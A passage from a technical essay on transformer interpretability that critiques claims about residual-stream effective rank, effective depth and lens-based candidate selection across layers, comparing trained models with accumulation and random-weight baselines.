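| 1 | 10 | 90 | 91 | 36 |
| 1/3 | 10 | 90 | 60 | 12 |
| 1/9 | 10 | 90 | 30 | 10 |

When the MLP output is three times as long as the attention output, all 100 directions are equally strong. As the attention output grows relative to the MLP output, attention's 10 directions dominate and the effective rank of the update falls. The participation ratio falls sooner because it gives less weight to faint directions. Each sublayer still writes as broadly as before, but a reader who sees only the update curve might conclude that later layers write more selectively.

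However, a shift in balance is unlikely to explain the mid-network peak in Qwen2.5. The MLP output is longest relative to the attention output in the first and last phases, so if the MLP always wrote more broadly than attention, the shift would tend to raise the rank at both ends and lower it in the middle. The early rise must have another cause, such as a broadening of one or both outputs. The late fall is easier to explain if the last MLPs in Qwen2.5, which dominate the late updates, are as narrow as those in Llama 3.1 8B. The fall would then mainly reflect a few MLPs rather than a change in the layers as a whole.

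Correlation between the outputs also affects the rank of the update, because the MLP receives attention's output and can cancel part of it. If an MLP writes equally strongly along 90 directions, and along 10 of them exactly cancels the attention output, the update has an effective rank of 80, which is lower than the MLP's own 90. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to plot the rank of the attention output, the MLP output and their sum at every layer, along with the lengths of the two outputs and the correlation between them.

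## How much of the pattern follows from adding updates together?

The residual stream is a running sum, so early layers add to a small sum and late layers to a large one. Some features of the curves would therefore appear even if every layer did the same kind of work. Two baselines help separate these features from those that require layers with different roles: a stack of identical layers whose updates are unrelated to one another, and a transformer with random weights.

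### Rank in a stack of identical layers

The ordinary rank of a sum of matrices is at most the sum of their ranks. If the embeddings span 100 directions and each layer's update spans 100, the states can span at most 200 directions after one layer and 300 after two, and never more than the model's width. Effective rank can exceed this bound, for example when a layer cancels one very large vector and leaves many weak directions. But states tend to gain directions early and then run out of new ones.

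Suppose each layer writes evenly along its own random set of $k$ directions in a model of width $d$, and updates from different layers are uncorrelated. If we ignore the embedding, the participation ratio of the states after $\ell$ layers is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\text{PR}_\ell} \approx \frac{1}{\ell k} + \frac{1}{d}\Big(1 - \frac{1}{\ell}\Big)$$

The table uses a width of 4,096 and 1,000 directions per layer.

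| Layer | Participation ratio of updates | Participation ratio of states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,608 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 2,309 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 2,953 |
| 16 | 1,000 | 3,432 |
| 32 | 1,000 | 3,735 |

In a baseline of identical layers, the effective rank of the states reaches 79% of its final value a quarter of the way through the stack, then levels off. A similar curve in trained models therefore doesn't support Lombardo and colleagues' interpretation that early layers seed candidate tokens until the stream's capacity saturates. The effective rank of the updates stays flat in this baseline, so a peak in the middle and a fall at the end require layers that differ.

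### Length

When an update is perpendicular to the state, their squared lengths add, by Pythagoras. If every update has length 1 and the starting vector is negligible, the state has length $\sqrt{\ell}$ after $\ell$ layers. The fourth update is then half as long as the state it produces, and the 25th is a fifth as long.

Untrained models behave much like this. Csordás and colleagues point out that each sublayer works from a normalised input, so at initialisation all sublayers write vectors of the same expected length while the stream keeps growing. Later updates therefore turn the stream less. Training could compensate by enlarging the weights of later layers, but weight decay, which most models use, discourages this by penalising large weights. Everett measured the stream's growth in random networks made only of MLP layers. After 384 layers, the typical size of a coordinate had grown about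 14.5-fold, close to the 13.9-fold growth that the square-root rule predicts for that design.

Gahtan and colleagues measured the length of updates relative to the state in six trained models and averaged it over layers. The right-hand column below gives the average of $1/\sqrt{\ell}$ for the same number of layers.

| Model | Layers | Measured ratio | Equal perpendicular updates |
|---|---|---|---|
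| Pythia 160M | 12 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 16 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 32 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 40 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 64 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

The match is close for such a crude baseline. Layers of deeper models change the state less on average, and most of that difference seems to follow from adding updates together.

An average over layers doesn't show where the growth happens, though. Everett found that the stream in trained GPT-2 Small and Medium grows faster than at initialisation, mostly in the final layers. This fits the finding of Lombardo and colleagues that updates become up to ten times longer in the last phase. Updates must lengthen somewhat to stay the same size relative to the growing state. If every layer adds a perpendicular update 30% as long as the state, both the state and the updates grow by 4.4% per layer.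 But over 13 layers, about a fifth of a 64-layer model, that comes to a factor of only 1.75, so most of a tenfold increase needs another explanation.

### How small is a small cosine?

Two random vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular. Their average absolute cosine is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}$$

The chance level for the cosine is 0.012 for a width of 4,096 and 0.020 for the 1,536 dimensions of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Lombardo and colleagues call updates nearly orthogonal to the state without giving a chance level. In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.1 is eight times the chance level, even though the corresponding angle of 84° looks perpendicular on a plot.

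A small cosine between the update and the state can also matter in practice. If $c$ is this cosine and $r$ is the update's length divided by the state's, adding the update increases the state's squared length by a fraction $r^2 + 2cr$. With $r = 0.2$ and $c = 0.1$, both terms are 0.04, so the squared length grows by 8%, twice as much as it would if the update were orthogonal to the state.

The formula assumes that vectors are spread evenly over all dimensions, but real ones are not. If they were spread evenly over only 100 directions, the average would be 0.08. A fairer baseline would pair each update with the state at a position in some other text. This would keep the uneven spread of both sets of vectors and remove only the link between an update and its own state.

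Updates with a cosine of exactly zero can leave the states in the plane they already span, or even lower the rank. Take two tokens whose states are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If a layer adds (0, 1) to the first and (−1, 0) to the second, the states become (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and the rank stays at 2. If it adds (1, 0) to the second token instead, both states become (1, 1), and the rank falls to 1.

### Effective depth

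Gahtan and colleagues worked out how similar the states at different layers should be if they were sums of unrelated updates. They score the similarity of two layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1. It is high when texts that have similar states after one layer also have similar states after the other. For matrices $H_i$ and $H_j$ of states after layers $i$ and $j$, with the means subtracted,

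$$\text{CKA}(H_i, H_j) = \frac{\lVert H_j^\top H_i\rVert_F^2}{\lVert H_i^\top H_i\rVert_F\,\lVert H_j^\top H_j\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Rotating one set of states or multiplying it by a constant makes no difference.

They define effective depth as a weighted sum over the distances between layers, which simplifies to one divided by the average CKA over all pairs of layers, counting each layer's pairing with itself:

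$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\text{CKA}(H_i, H_j)}$$

It equals the number of layers $L$ if the states are all unrelated, and 1 if they are all the same.

Now suppose that updates from different layers are uncorrelated and all have the same covariance $\Sigma$. After layer $i$ the states have covariance $i\Sigma$. A later state, after layer $j$, is the earlier one plus unrelated updates, so the covariance between the two is also $i\Sigma$, and their CKA is $i^2/(i \times j) = i/j$. With three layers the similarities are:

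| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Layer 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Layer 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The nine entries sum to 6, so the effective depth is 9/6 = 1.5. In general, the $j$th layer adds exactly $j$ to the sum, which makes the total $L(L+1)/2$ and gives

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2L}{L+1}$$

For 32 layers this is 1.94, and it stays below 2 however deep the model is. A low effective depth therefore doesn't mean that a model uses only one or two of its layers.

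The same calculation may explain part of the phase structure. It gives neighbouring layers a similarity of $i/(i+1)$, which climbs from 0.5 to 0.9 by the ninth layer and then flattens. If the readout subspaces change roughly in proportion to the states, their similarity should follow a similar curve. Before smoothing, the method that Lombardo and colleagues use to find boundaries would then place the first one at layer $\sqrt{L+2} - 1$. That is layer 4.5 of 28 (16% of depth) and layer 7.1 of 64 (11%), compared with a reported average of 20%. The boundary would also move by only 0.07 layers for each layer added, which is fairly close to the 0.11 in Qwen2.5 but well below the 0.26 in OLMo2. So the first phase, and its nearly fixed length in Qwen2.5, could largely result from adding updates together.

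### Trained models fall short of the reference

Gahtan and colleagues measured sixteen models with 6 to 64 layers on 10,000 web passages, averaging each layer's states over the tokens of a passage. Fifteen had an effective depth 20–44% below $2L/(L+1)$. Effective depth was 1.15 for OLMo 2 7B and 1.47 for Llama 3.1 8B, so their average similarities were 0.87 and 0.68, compared with 0.52 for unrelated updates. Because effective depth can't go below 1, the largest possible shortfall for a 32-layer model is 48%. The smaller Qwen3.5 models, with shortfalls of 41–44%, are close to that limit.

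The team then made the reference more realistic in steps. They first gave the updates their measured sizes but kept them uncorrelated, and all sixteen models fell 17–77% below this reference. Large late updates outweigh what came before and make the states less alike, so this reference is usually higher than the simple one (about 3.7 for OLMo 2 7B). It also accounts for the exception, Gemma 3 12B, which is 18% above the simple reference but 49% below this one. Including the starting state hardly changed the results. When the team also included the measured similarity between updates, every model was above the reference, by 3–89%, so correlated updates are more than enough to explain the shortfall.

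Massive activations at the first token could distort an average over a passage, so the team ran several controls. When every token's state was rescaled to length 1 before averaging, all sixteen models, including Gemma 3 12B, had a shortfall of 30–45%. Removing the strongest direction from each layer gave shortfalls of 20–43%. Using only the second token of each passage gave a shortfall in every model except the six-layer Pythia 70M. In Llama 3.1 8B, excluding the first token increased the shortfall from 24% to 41%, so the massive activation had made the layers look less similar than they were.

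These controls also show that the three OLMo 2 models have no massive activation at the first token, as expected from their architecture. The first token's state reaches at most 2.7 times the length of the others in these models, compared with 310 times in Llama 3.1 8B.

The effective depth of the updates themselves should equal the number of layers if the updates are unrelated, but in six models it was between 1.3 and 2.1. The method lowers this number in two ways. First, finite samples make unrelated vectors look similar. With 10,000 passages and a width of 4,096, evenly spread random vectors have a CKA of about 0.29. Second, averaging over a passage removes most of what is specific to single tokens and leaves topic and style, which many layers probably respond to. Still, updates from neighbouring layers had an average similarity of 0.60 to 0.85, more than sampling error alone would produce.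 Whether updates at individual positions are as strongly correlated is unknown.

An experiment on small models gives limited support to the idea that carrying the old state forward keeps effective depth low. The team trained 12-layer models on Shakespeare's text, one character at a time, and multiplied the old state by a factor $\gamma$ before adding each sublayer's output. Effective depth was 1.1 for $\gamma = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.75$, 1.5 for $\gamma = 0.5$, and 3.2 for $\gamma = 0.25$. But the models with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.25$ learned almost nothing beyond how often each character occurs, so it is hard to attribute their higher effective depth to the smaller $\gamma$ alone.

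### Correlated and perpendicular at once

Updates can be correlated across layers and still be perpendicular to the state. Suppose one layer adds (1, 0) for texts about sport and (−1, 0) for texts about cooking, and the next adds (0, 1) for sport and (0, −1) for cooking. Each of the second layer's updates is perpendicular to the state it is added to. But both layers separate the texts in the same way, and CKA ignores rotation, so the CKA similarity of their updates is 1.

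The final states, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), lie on one line, so their rank stayed at 1 even though the second layer wrote along a new direction. If that layer had written (0, 1) for English and (0, −1) for French, the four kinds of text would have ended up at the corners of a square, with rank 2. How the state rank grows therefore depends on whether a layer's updates vary independently of the earlier ones, which their cosine with the state doesn't measure.

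### Random weights

Layers with random weights have no learned roles, so any pattern they produce comes from the architecture and the input. Everett measured the effective rank of the states in random MLP networks of width 256. When each MLP had only one weight matrix, the effective rank fell from 23% of the width at layer 32 to 1% at layer 512. It fell because the ReLU activation function never gives a negative output, so each layer's average update has a component along the same fixed direction, and the sum of these components grows in proportion to depth. Transformer MLPs have a second matrix after the activation, which turns each layer's average update into a different random direction. When the random networks included this matrix, the sum of the averages grew only with about the square root of depth, and the effective rank stayed near half the width.

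Attention works against this at random initialisation by making the tokens of a text more alike. In *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021), Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas proved that attention layers alone make all tokens converge extremely fast towards a single vector, and that skip connections counteract this. Skip connections may not prevent the convergence completely. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) found that in transformers with random internal weights, the final states of different tokens in a passage were more alike in deeper models. This similarity would lower within-prompt rank more than pooled rank.

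*LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) reports that the states of a complete 28-layer model were spread almost evenly over all directions at random initialisation. Early in training, their effective rank collapsed in nearly every layer, then partly recovered. The data were time series, not text, so the details may not carry over. But if a model's states are already close to full rank, their effective rank cannot rise much across the early layers. The rise in trained language models therefore seems to require both training, which makes the early states narrow, and accumulation, which then widens them.

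Gahtan and colleagues found that the effective depth of untrained models is also below $2L/(L+1)$, so correlated updates don't require training. A plausible reason is that a random layer applies a roughly linear map to a state that has barely changed since the previous layer. Its updates then separate the texts much as the state does, but along different directions.

Training changes effective depth, but not in the same direction for every model. It lowered the effective depth of Qwen3.5 2B from 1.51 to 1.08 and raised that of Llama 3.1 8B from 1.11 to 1.50, on a scale where 1 is the minimum and unrelated updates give just over 1.9. The team describes trained and random models as having similar values because it divides effective depth by the number of layers, which shrinks the differences to at most 0.018.

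### Features that neither baseline reproduces

| Feature in trained models | Identical, unrelated layers | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| State rank rises early, then levels off | Yes, if each layer writes narrowly | No, high from the start |
| Updates shrink relative to the state through most of the network | Yes | Yes |
| Cosine between update and state is small | Yes | Yes |
| Neighbouring readout subspaces grow more similar early on | Probably | Not measured |
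| Update rank peaks in the middle and falls late | No, flat | Probably not |
| Updates grow up to tenfold in the last phase | No | No |
| Absolute cosine is highest in the last phase | No | No |
| Neighbouring readout subspaces grow less similar late | No | Not measured |

Three features appear in neither baseline: the rise and fall of update rank, the surge in update length and the late rise in cosine. The case is weakest for update rank, because its result for random weights is inferred rather than measured. The weights in every layer of an untrained model are drawn in the same way, and every layer receives normalised inputs, so the updates should have similar ranks unless the spread of the states changes a lot with depth. Running untrained copies of Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 on the same text would test this. The late drop in readout similarity could be a fourth feature, if it isn't an artefact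 of lenses that have almost nothing left to correct.

Most of these features appear in the last phase. The final layers of trained models do something that accumulation can't explain, but the evidence that the early layers have a distinct role is much weaker. The middle layers' only remaining distinctive feature is the peak in update rank.

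## Does the rank curve show where candidates are selected?

Lombardo and colleagues interpret the rise, peak and fall of update rank as the model choosing its next token. In their account, early layers introduce several candidates, middle layers come to favor one, and late layers write the chosen token. Their lens readings fit parts of this account, but the rank curve itself adds little support. Rank counts the directions that updates use across many token positions, while the model selects a candidate separately at each position, so either the rank or the selection can change without the other.

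### The argument for seeding, sorting and writing

On this account, when the prompt is "The capital of France is", the early layers add "Paris", "a", "located" and other plausible continuations to the state together, and the rank of the states rises until the stream's capacity is used up. The middle layers then strengthen "Paris" and weaken its rivals. This needs no new directions, so the rank of the states stays level. The last layers convert "Paris" into the form that the unembedding uses, through long updates along few directions.

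The evidence about candidates comes from lenses. At each layer, Lombardo and colleagues counted how often the model's final prediction ranked first (top-1) or among the first five (top-5).

| | First layer | First phase | Middle phase | Last phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned lens, top-1 | 20% or 28–33% | Rises to 35% | Rises to about 56% | Keeps rising |
| Learned lens, top-5 rate ÷ top-1 rate | About 2.0 | 1.74–1.87 | Falls | 1.2–1.5 |
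| Logit lens, top-1 | Not stated | About 1% | 3–10% | 30–50% |

By the end of the middle phase, the learned lens finds the eventual token at more than half of all positions, while the logit lens finds it at no more than a tenth. Much of the prediction can therefore be decoded from the state, but along directions that the unembedding doesn't use. The gap between the lenses closes in the last phase, when the updates also lengthen and usually narrow. Oskin likewise reports that the residual stream reaches token coordinates only very late. Of the three claims, the one that late layers write the prediction out is the best supported, mostly by the comparison of the two lenses rather than by rank.

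The evidence for seeding is weaker, partly because the paper gives two figures for the top-1 rate at the first layer: about 20% in the introduction and 28–33% in the results section. With a top-5 to top-1 ratio of 2.0, the top-5 rate would be about 40% or 56–66%. The first phase adds 15 percentage points to the top-1 rate if it starts at 20%, but only two if it starts at 33%. In the second case, nearly all the seeding that the lens can detect is over after one layer.

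Both learned-lens measures also change smoothly through all three phases in all eight models. They show no break at either boundary, so they give no evidence that one kind of work stops there and another begins.

### Directions across a corpus and candidates at one position

Four hypothetical layers show how weakly the two counts are related. The ranks are calculated without subtracting the mean from the matrices, and all the directions are perpendicular and equally strong.

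| What the layer writes at each position | Candidates per position | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| One of 500 directions, each equally often | 1 | 500 |
| A mix of the same ten directions, in proportions that vary | 10 | At most 10 |
| An equal mix of the same ten directions | 10 | 1 |
| One of those ten directions, each equally often | 1 | 10 |

The first layer has only one candidate at each position, and it has the highest rank. From the third layer to the fourth, the number of candidates at each position falls from ten to one, and the rank rises from 1 to 10. Selecting a candidate can therefore raise the rank, because the selected tokens differ across positions.

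The same problem affects the last phase. Gupta and colleagues report that the ten most frequent tokens make up about 24% of English Wikipedia's text, and the next 90 and the next 900 make up about 18% each. Suppose a late layer writes only the selected token at each position, each of these 1,000 tokens has its own perpendicular direction, and tokens within each group are equally common. The effective rank would be about 820, even though every position has only one candidate. A fall in rank near the output shows that updates at different positions have become more alike, not that each position has converged on one token.

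Applying the entropy formula to the lens's probabilities at one position gives a better measure of candidates. If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the exponential of the entropy is 2.8, a soft count of the remaining candidates. Lombardo and colleagues instead report the ratio of top-5 to top-1 rates. That ratio falls when the token that ends up first is already first more often. It doesn't show how much probability the other candidates have, because a token in first place counts the same at 30% as at 99%.

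### What a trained lens can add

A learned lens can also find a candidate that the model has not yet computed. After the first layer, the state at the word "United" still consists largely of that token's embedding, $e$. Leaving out normalisation, the lens computes

$$\text{scores} = W_U\,(A\,e + b)$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding. With a suitable matrix $A$, this amounts to a table of which tokens tend to follow which, and it can give "States" a high score from the word "United" alone. Elhage and colleagues made a similar point about a transformer with no layers at all, which can learn only such word-pair statistics.

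Training the lens to match the model's own output, as Belrose and colleagues did, doesn't solve this timing problem. The full model gives "States" a high probability after "United", so the training rewards a lens for predicting "States" at the first layer, even if the model itself makes that prediction ten layers later.

*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) gives some idea of how much the embeddings can contribute. The study looked for small subsets of a model's weights that reproduce word-pair statistics, and found them even in models whose layers had random weights, as long as the embeddings and unembedding came from a trained model. These were not enough by themselves, so something has to connect them, and a learned lens could. The paper notes that this may matter for interpreting tuned-lens results.

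Lombardo and colleagues checked only that their lenses performed about as well on held-out text as on training text. That rules out overfitting, but a lens that had learned word-pair statistics would pass the same test. They report no word-pair baseline and no lenses trained on models with random weights. The simplest control would be a lens trained on the embeddings before the first layer. If it also found the eventual token 28% of the time, the first-layer result would not be evidence of what the first layer does. Keeping the trained embeddings, randomising the layers and training new lenses would extend the check to later layers.

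Gupta and colleagues tested for a different bias. Frequent tokens contribute more to the training loss, which might make the lens favour them. The team retrained a lens for Pythia-6.9B with the weight of "the" in the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top guess in the early layers. They also found that the lens's average probability for each token matched the model's final average, but any lens with a trainable bias term should come close to that average, even if it can extract little from the state. The tests are evidence against an excess of frequent tokens caused by the training loss, but they don't show how much of the lens's output reflects the model's computation and how much the lens adds.

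The early layers' correct predictions may also have little to do with the context. In Pythia-6.9B, almost all first-layer predictions from outside the 100 most frequent tokens had changed by the final layer, so the correct ones were nearly all very common tokens. Predicting "the" or a comma doesn't show that a layer has produced a set of candidates that suit the text.

The logit lens gives the opposite result for the same layers. Using it, Gupta and colleagues found that tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent dominated the early guesses. They plausibly attribute this to the logit lens failing on early states. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues measured a gap of 4 to 5 bits between the logit lens's average distribution and the model's own for most layers. By comparison, Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits. Still, if the early candidates depend so heavily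 on the readout, the learned lens needs its own controls before anyone can treat its guesses as the model's.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, preferred the logit lens for a different reason. They wanted to know how close a state is to one the model can read the answer from directly, not what the state could become after more processing.

### Other reasons for the rank to fall late

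Frequent tokens could narrow the late updates even if every candidate is already settled. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens account for about a third of the final predictions, so updates that write those tokens would repeat the same few directions. The size of this effect depends on the formula used to measure rank. In the example with 1,000 token directions, uneven frequencies lower the effective rank only from 1,000 to 820, but the participation ratio to about 59.

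*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes neurons in the last layer of Pythia 410M that raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Each neuron writes along one fixed direction and moves the prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies. If such neurons made up a large part of the late updates, they would make the updates at different positions more alike, regardless of which token scores highest.

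Stolfo and colleagues also studied entropy neurons, which change the model's confidence with little effect on which token scores highest. The unembedding of GPT-2 Small has about a dozen directions with almost no effect on token scores, and entropy neurons write almost entirely along them. Their output makes the state longer, so the final normalisation scales it down more and all the token scores shrink together.

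Suppose a state has length 3, and an entropy neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 4 along one of these directions. The state now has length 5, so after normalisation every score is three-fifths of what it would have been without the neuron. If the leading token was 3 points ahead of its only rival, its lead drops to 1.8 and its probability from 95% to 86%, but it still ranks first.

To test this mechanism, the team replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss on 25,600 tokens, once normally and once with the normalisation scale held fixed. Holding the scale fixed removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons, and in some cases most of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The team found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, but did not test Qwen2.5 or OLMo2.

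Later studies support the mechanism but complicate the separation between confidence and choice. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed the normalisation from GPT-2 models, which disabled the entropy neurons, and the models' confidence became a worse guide to their accuracy. The average gap between the two rose from about 0.019 to 0.034 (the paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, which lies outside its own confidence interval). *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that switching off entropy neurons had a larger effect than switching off random neurons on whether models relied on the prompt or on stored knowledge. These neurons can therefore also affect the answer when the leading candidates are close.

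Confidence adjustment could produce the late fall, but this explanation works well only if the measure is sensitive to a few strong directions, as the one that Lombardo and colleagues used may be. Suppose a layer writes along 1,000 equally strong directions that affect token choice, plus one that adjusts confidence and has as much variance as the other 1,000 combined. The extra direction lowers the participation ratio from 1,000 to 4, but it lowers the effective rank only to about 930. In addition, Stolfo and colleagues examined only last-layer neurons, whereas the last phase covers about a fifth of the network.

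The third possible cause is the removal of massive activations in the last layers of Qwen2.5 models. Belrose and colleagues found related evidence in Pythia 12B, where two outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance of the states from that layer on. They also found that the covariance often changes sharply at the final layer. These findings show that a few dimensions can dominate comparisons between layers, but they do not show that cancelling those dimensions lowers the rank of the updates.

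These explanations could all be true at once, and researchers could separate their effects using activations they already have. They would recompute the rank of the late updates without the first position, then without the directions that the unembedding ignores, then with the final predictions reweighted so that every token counts equally. If the rank still fell after all three changes, the cause would have to be something more specific to late processing.

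### Following candidates through the layers

Some studies track the candidates without using effective rank, and they find that selection happens at very different depths. Gupta and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which a tuned lens gives the eventual token as its top prediction in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers. On average, this was around layer 5 for words such as "the" and "a", and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. When the answer to a factual question was three tokens long, Pythia reached the first token at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12.

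The smooth curves of Lombardo and colleagues average over all these cases. A gradual rise in the average top-1 rate could therefore come from slow sorting at every position or from sudden choices at different layers for different tokens.

The best evidence that models collect candidates first and choose later comes from questions with a fixed set of answers. Gupta and colleagues gave models four worked examples followed by a new question, and tracked the rank of each valid answer across layers. On a multiple-choice exam, A, B, C and D usually reached the top ranks within the first half of the network, but the leading letter kept changing through later layers. In a sentiment task, "positive" led on average until the last layer. Experiments that transplant states between tasks also support the idea that models collect candidates before choosing one.

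This resembles seeding and sorting, but the examples in the prompt had already shown the model which answers were allowed, so it may have collected the four letters just by recognising the format. Ordinary text doesn't list the possible answers, so the result may not extend to next-token prediction in general. The top candidates under the lens also aren't always allowed answers. In Llama 3 8B, "neutral" ranked in the top two in the middle layers of the sentiment task, although it wasn't an option.

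Curth and colleagues found a different pattern near the output. They gave models with up to 14 billion parameters short stories about families that required combining 2 to 10 relationships. Each story ended in a sentence such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", so the next token had to name a relationship. In every model, the logit lens gave family words a very high probability from about two-thirds of the way through the layers, although this happened later in Qwen2.5 than in the other model families.

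In the final layers of almost all the models, that probability dipped. The entropy of the predictions, which had fallen as family words became readable, rose again. Curth and colleagues suggest that the final layers restructure the distribution over answers, perhaps to improve calibration. If the same happens on ordinary text, the number of plausible candidates grows at the depth where update rank usually falls. Lombardo and colleagues call their last phase "focal convergence", which implies that the number shrinks.

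Phi-4-Reasoning had the largest drop in accuracy. On the longest stories, it reached up to 50% at intermediate layers but 10% at the final layer, where it often predicted a blank line to fill in. The researchers partly attribute this to the prompt, which didn't follow the format used in the model's later training. The model may have computed the relationship but predicted that the text would continue with something else, so the drop should be interpreted with caution.

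*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) also found that late layers can make a good prediction worse. On sequences from an artificial random process, where the correct probabilities are known, tuned-lens predictions were most accurate in early-to-middle layers. They were slightly less accurate in later layers, perhaps because expectations from ordinary text had more influence there.

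Other work suggests that a single direction in a model's states may be enough to judge an answer. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found such a direction by averaging the difference between a model's states after correct and incorrect answers to 50 questions. They then scored new answers by how far their states lay along it. On science questions, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 41% to 61%. A layer could add such a signal to the stream with almost no effect on the effective rank of its updates.

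Armstrong and colleagues put the best depth for this direction at 56–70% in five models, well before the final layers. This range is uncertain because they tested nothing earlier than about 56%, and for Llama 3.2 1B the layer they selected scored 44.7% while a later one, at 75% of depth, scored 53.2%. The method also runs the model separately on each complete answer, so it locates information about whether an answer is right, not where the model chooses among candidate next tokens.

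### Candidates and dimensions in the same model

The most direct test of the link between dimensions and selection uses tabular data rather than text. In *When Does Depth Help?*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied TabPFN-3, a transformer that reads labelled rows of a table and predicts the class of unlabelled ones. At each of its 24 main layers, they counted the principal directions needed to cover 90% of the variance in the states. This number rose in the early layers, stayed high through the middle and fell near the output. Randomising the weights flattened the curve on four datasets, so the pattern depends on training.

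To track candidates, the team averaged the states of the labelled rows in each class and measured the cosine between each unlabelled row and these averages. The margin between a row's two closest classes indicates how clearly one leads. Over 105 datasets, the average margin was 0.06 after the first layer, 0.13 at layer 9 and 0.15 at layer 20 (counting from zero), then rose to 0.25 at layer 23, the last. Datasets whose dimensionality fell more between layers 20 and 23 tended to have larger increases in margin (rank correlation 0.51).

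This is the best available evidence that a late fall in dimensionality accompanies candidate selection. But part of the correlation could come from the fall in dimensionality alone. Cosines between unrelated vectors grow by about 40% when the number of dimensions halves, so the gap between the two highest cosines could widen even if the model weren't separating the classes.

Gong and colleagues then repeated the measurement on rows whose predicted class had stopped changing by layer 9. They used 60 datasets in which at least 88% of rows had settled this early. For these rows, the average number of dimensions was 22.8 at layer 9, rose to 28.0 at layer 20 and fell to 13.3 at layer 23. The curve kept its shape even though the class had already been chosen, so in this model it can't be used to tell when the choice is made.

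The states also gained little new information about the class during the late fall in effective rank. The team trained small neural networks to predict the class from the states at each depth, and their accuracy improved by only 0.45 percentage points from layer 17 onwards, with a confidence interval that included zero. Accuracy did improve over the whole network, where linear readouts trained separately at each layer rose from 82.2% at layer 2 to 85.6% at the last layer.

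If anything, TabPFN-3 should show a closer link between rank and selection than a language model does. A table with three classes has only three candidates, shared by every row. If all the states moved close to their class averages, they would lie near three points, which span at most two dimensions after centring. A language model can select any of thousands of tokens, so the same kind of selection could leave the pooled rank high. Another difference is that Gong and colleagues measured states, whereas the late fall in rank in Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 appears only in the updates.

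The same comparison would work for a language model. Researchers could group token positions by the layer at which the leading token last changes, then plot the update rank for each group, using the same number of positions in each. The rank curve would carry information about selection if its peak and late fall moved with that layer, but not if positions that settle at layer 5 had the same curve as positions that settle at layer 27.

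## Do experiments that alter layers confirm the roles?

Experiments that delete, skip or edit layers partly confirm the roles. They support a broad division between earlier layers, which gather information from other tokens, and later layers, which adjust the current prediction. But none changes the effective rank of updates while holding everything else fixed, so they don't show that the shape of the rank curve matters to the model's predictions.

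Curves alone can't establish a layer's role, because nearly everything in a transformer changes with depth. Update length and lens accuracy both rise towards the output, so they correlate strongly even if neither affects the other. Comparing prompts at one fixed layer avoids this problem. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) makes this comparison for prompts that had not yet formed an attention sink. Adding the singular values of the states to attention measurements helped identify which prompts would form one within two layers, raising average precision (a ranking score with a maximum of 1) by 0.107. But the gain was close to zero on 372 new prompts for Qwen3-8B, and other differences between prompts could still explain the 0.107 gain.

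Altering the network gives more direct evidence. Deleting a layer shows whether later layers and the output depend on its update. Truncating activations to a few directions shows whether the discarded directions matter, and transplanting states from one prompt into another shows what information those states carry. But all three methods give later layers inputs unlike those in training, so it is useful to compare the results with the effect of an arbitrary change of the same size.

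### Deleting and swapping layers

When Belrose and colleagues deleted one layer at a time, only the first was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely affected how well the model predicted text.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The altered models generally kept 72–95% of the original prediction accuracy, except after some changes at the ends of the network. Deleting or moving the first layer spread the model's probability over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did the same in Pythia, but GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions after that swap.

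Swapping neighbouring middle layers did less damage than deleting layers. After a swap, both layers still add their updates to the same sum, so their order matters only if one layer's update depends on what the other has just added. These layers therefore seem to work largely independently of each other.

A layer's role can be important even if the model still gives the same answer without that layer, because several layers may share the role. Suppose a rival token starts 5 points ahead of "Paris", and each of ten layers moves "Paris" up by 1 point relative to it. With all ten layers, "Paris" wins by 5 points. Deleting any one layer only cuts the lead to 4, but deleting all ten makes the rival win.

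Lad and colleagues combined their results with other measurements to propose four stages, two years before Lombardo and colleagues proposed three phases.

| Stage | Proposed role | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join neighbouring tokens into words and names | The first layer is crucial, and early heads attend more to the previous five tokens |
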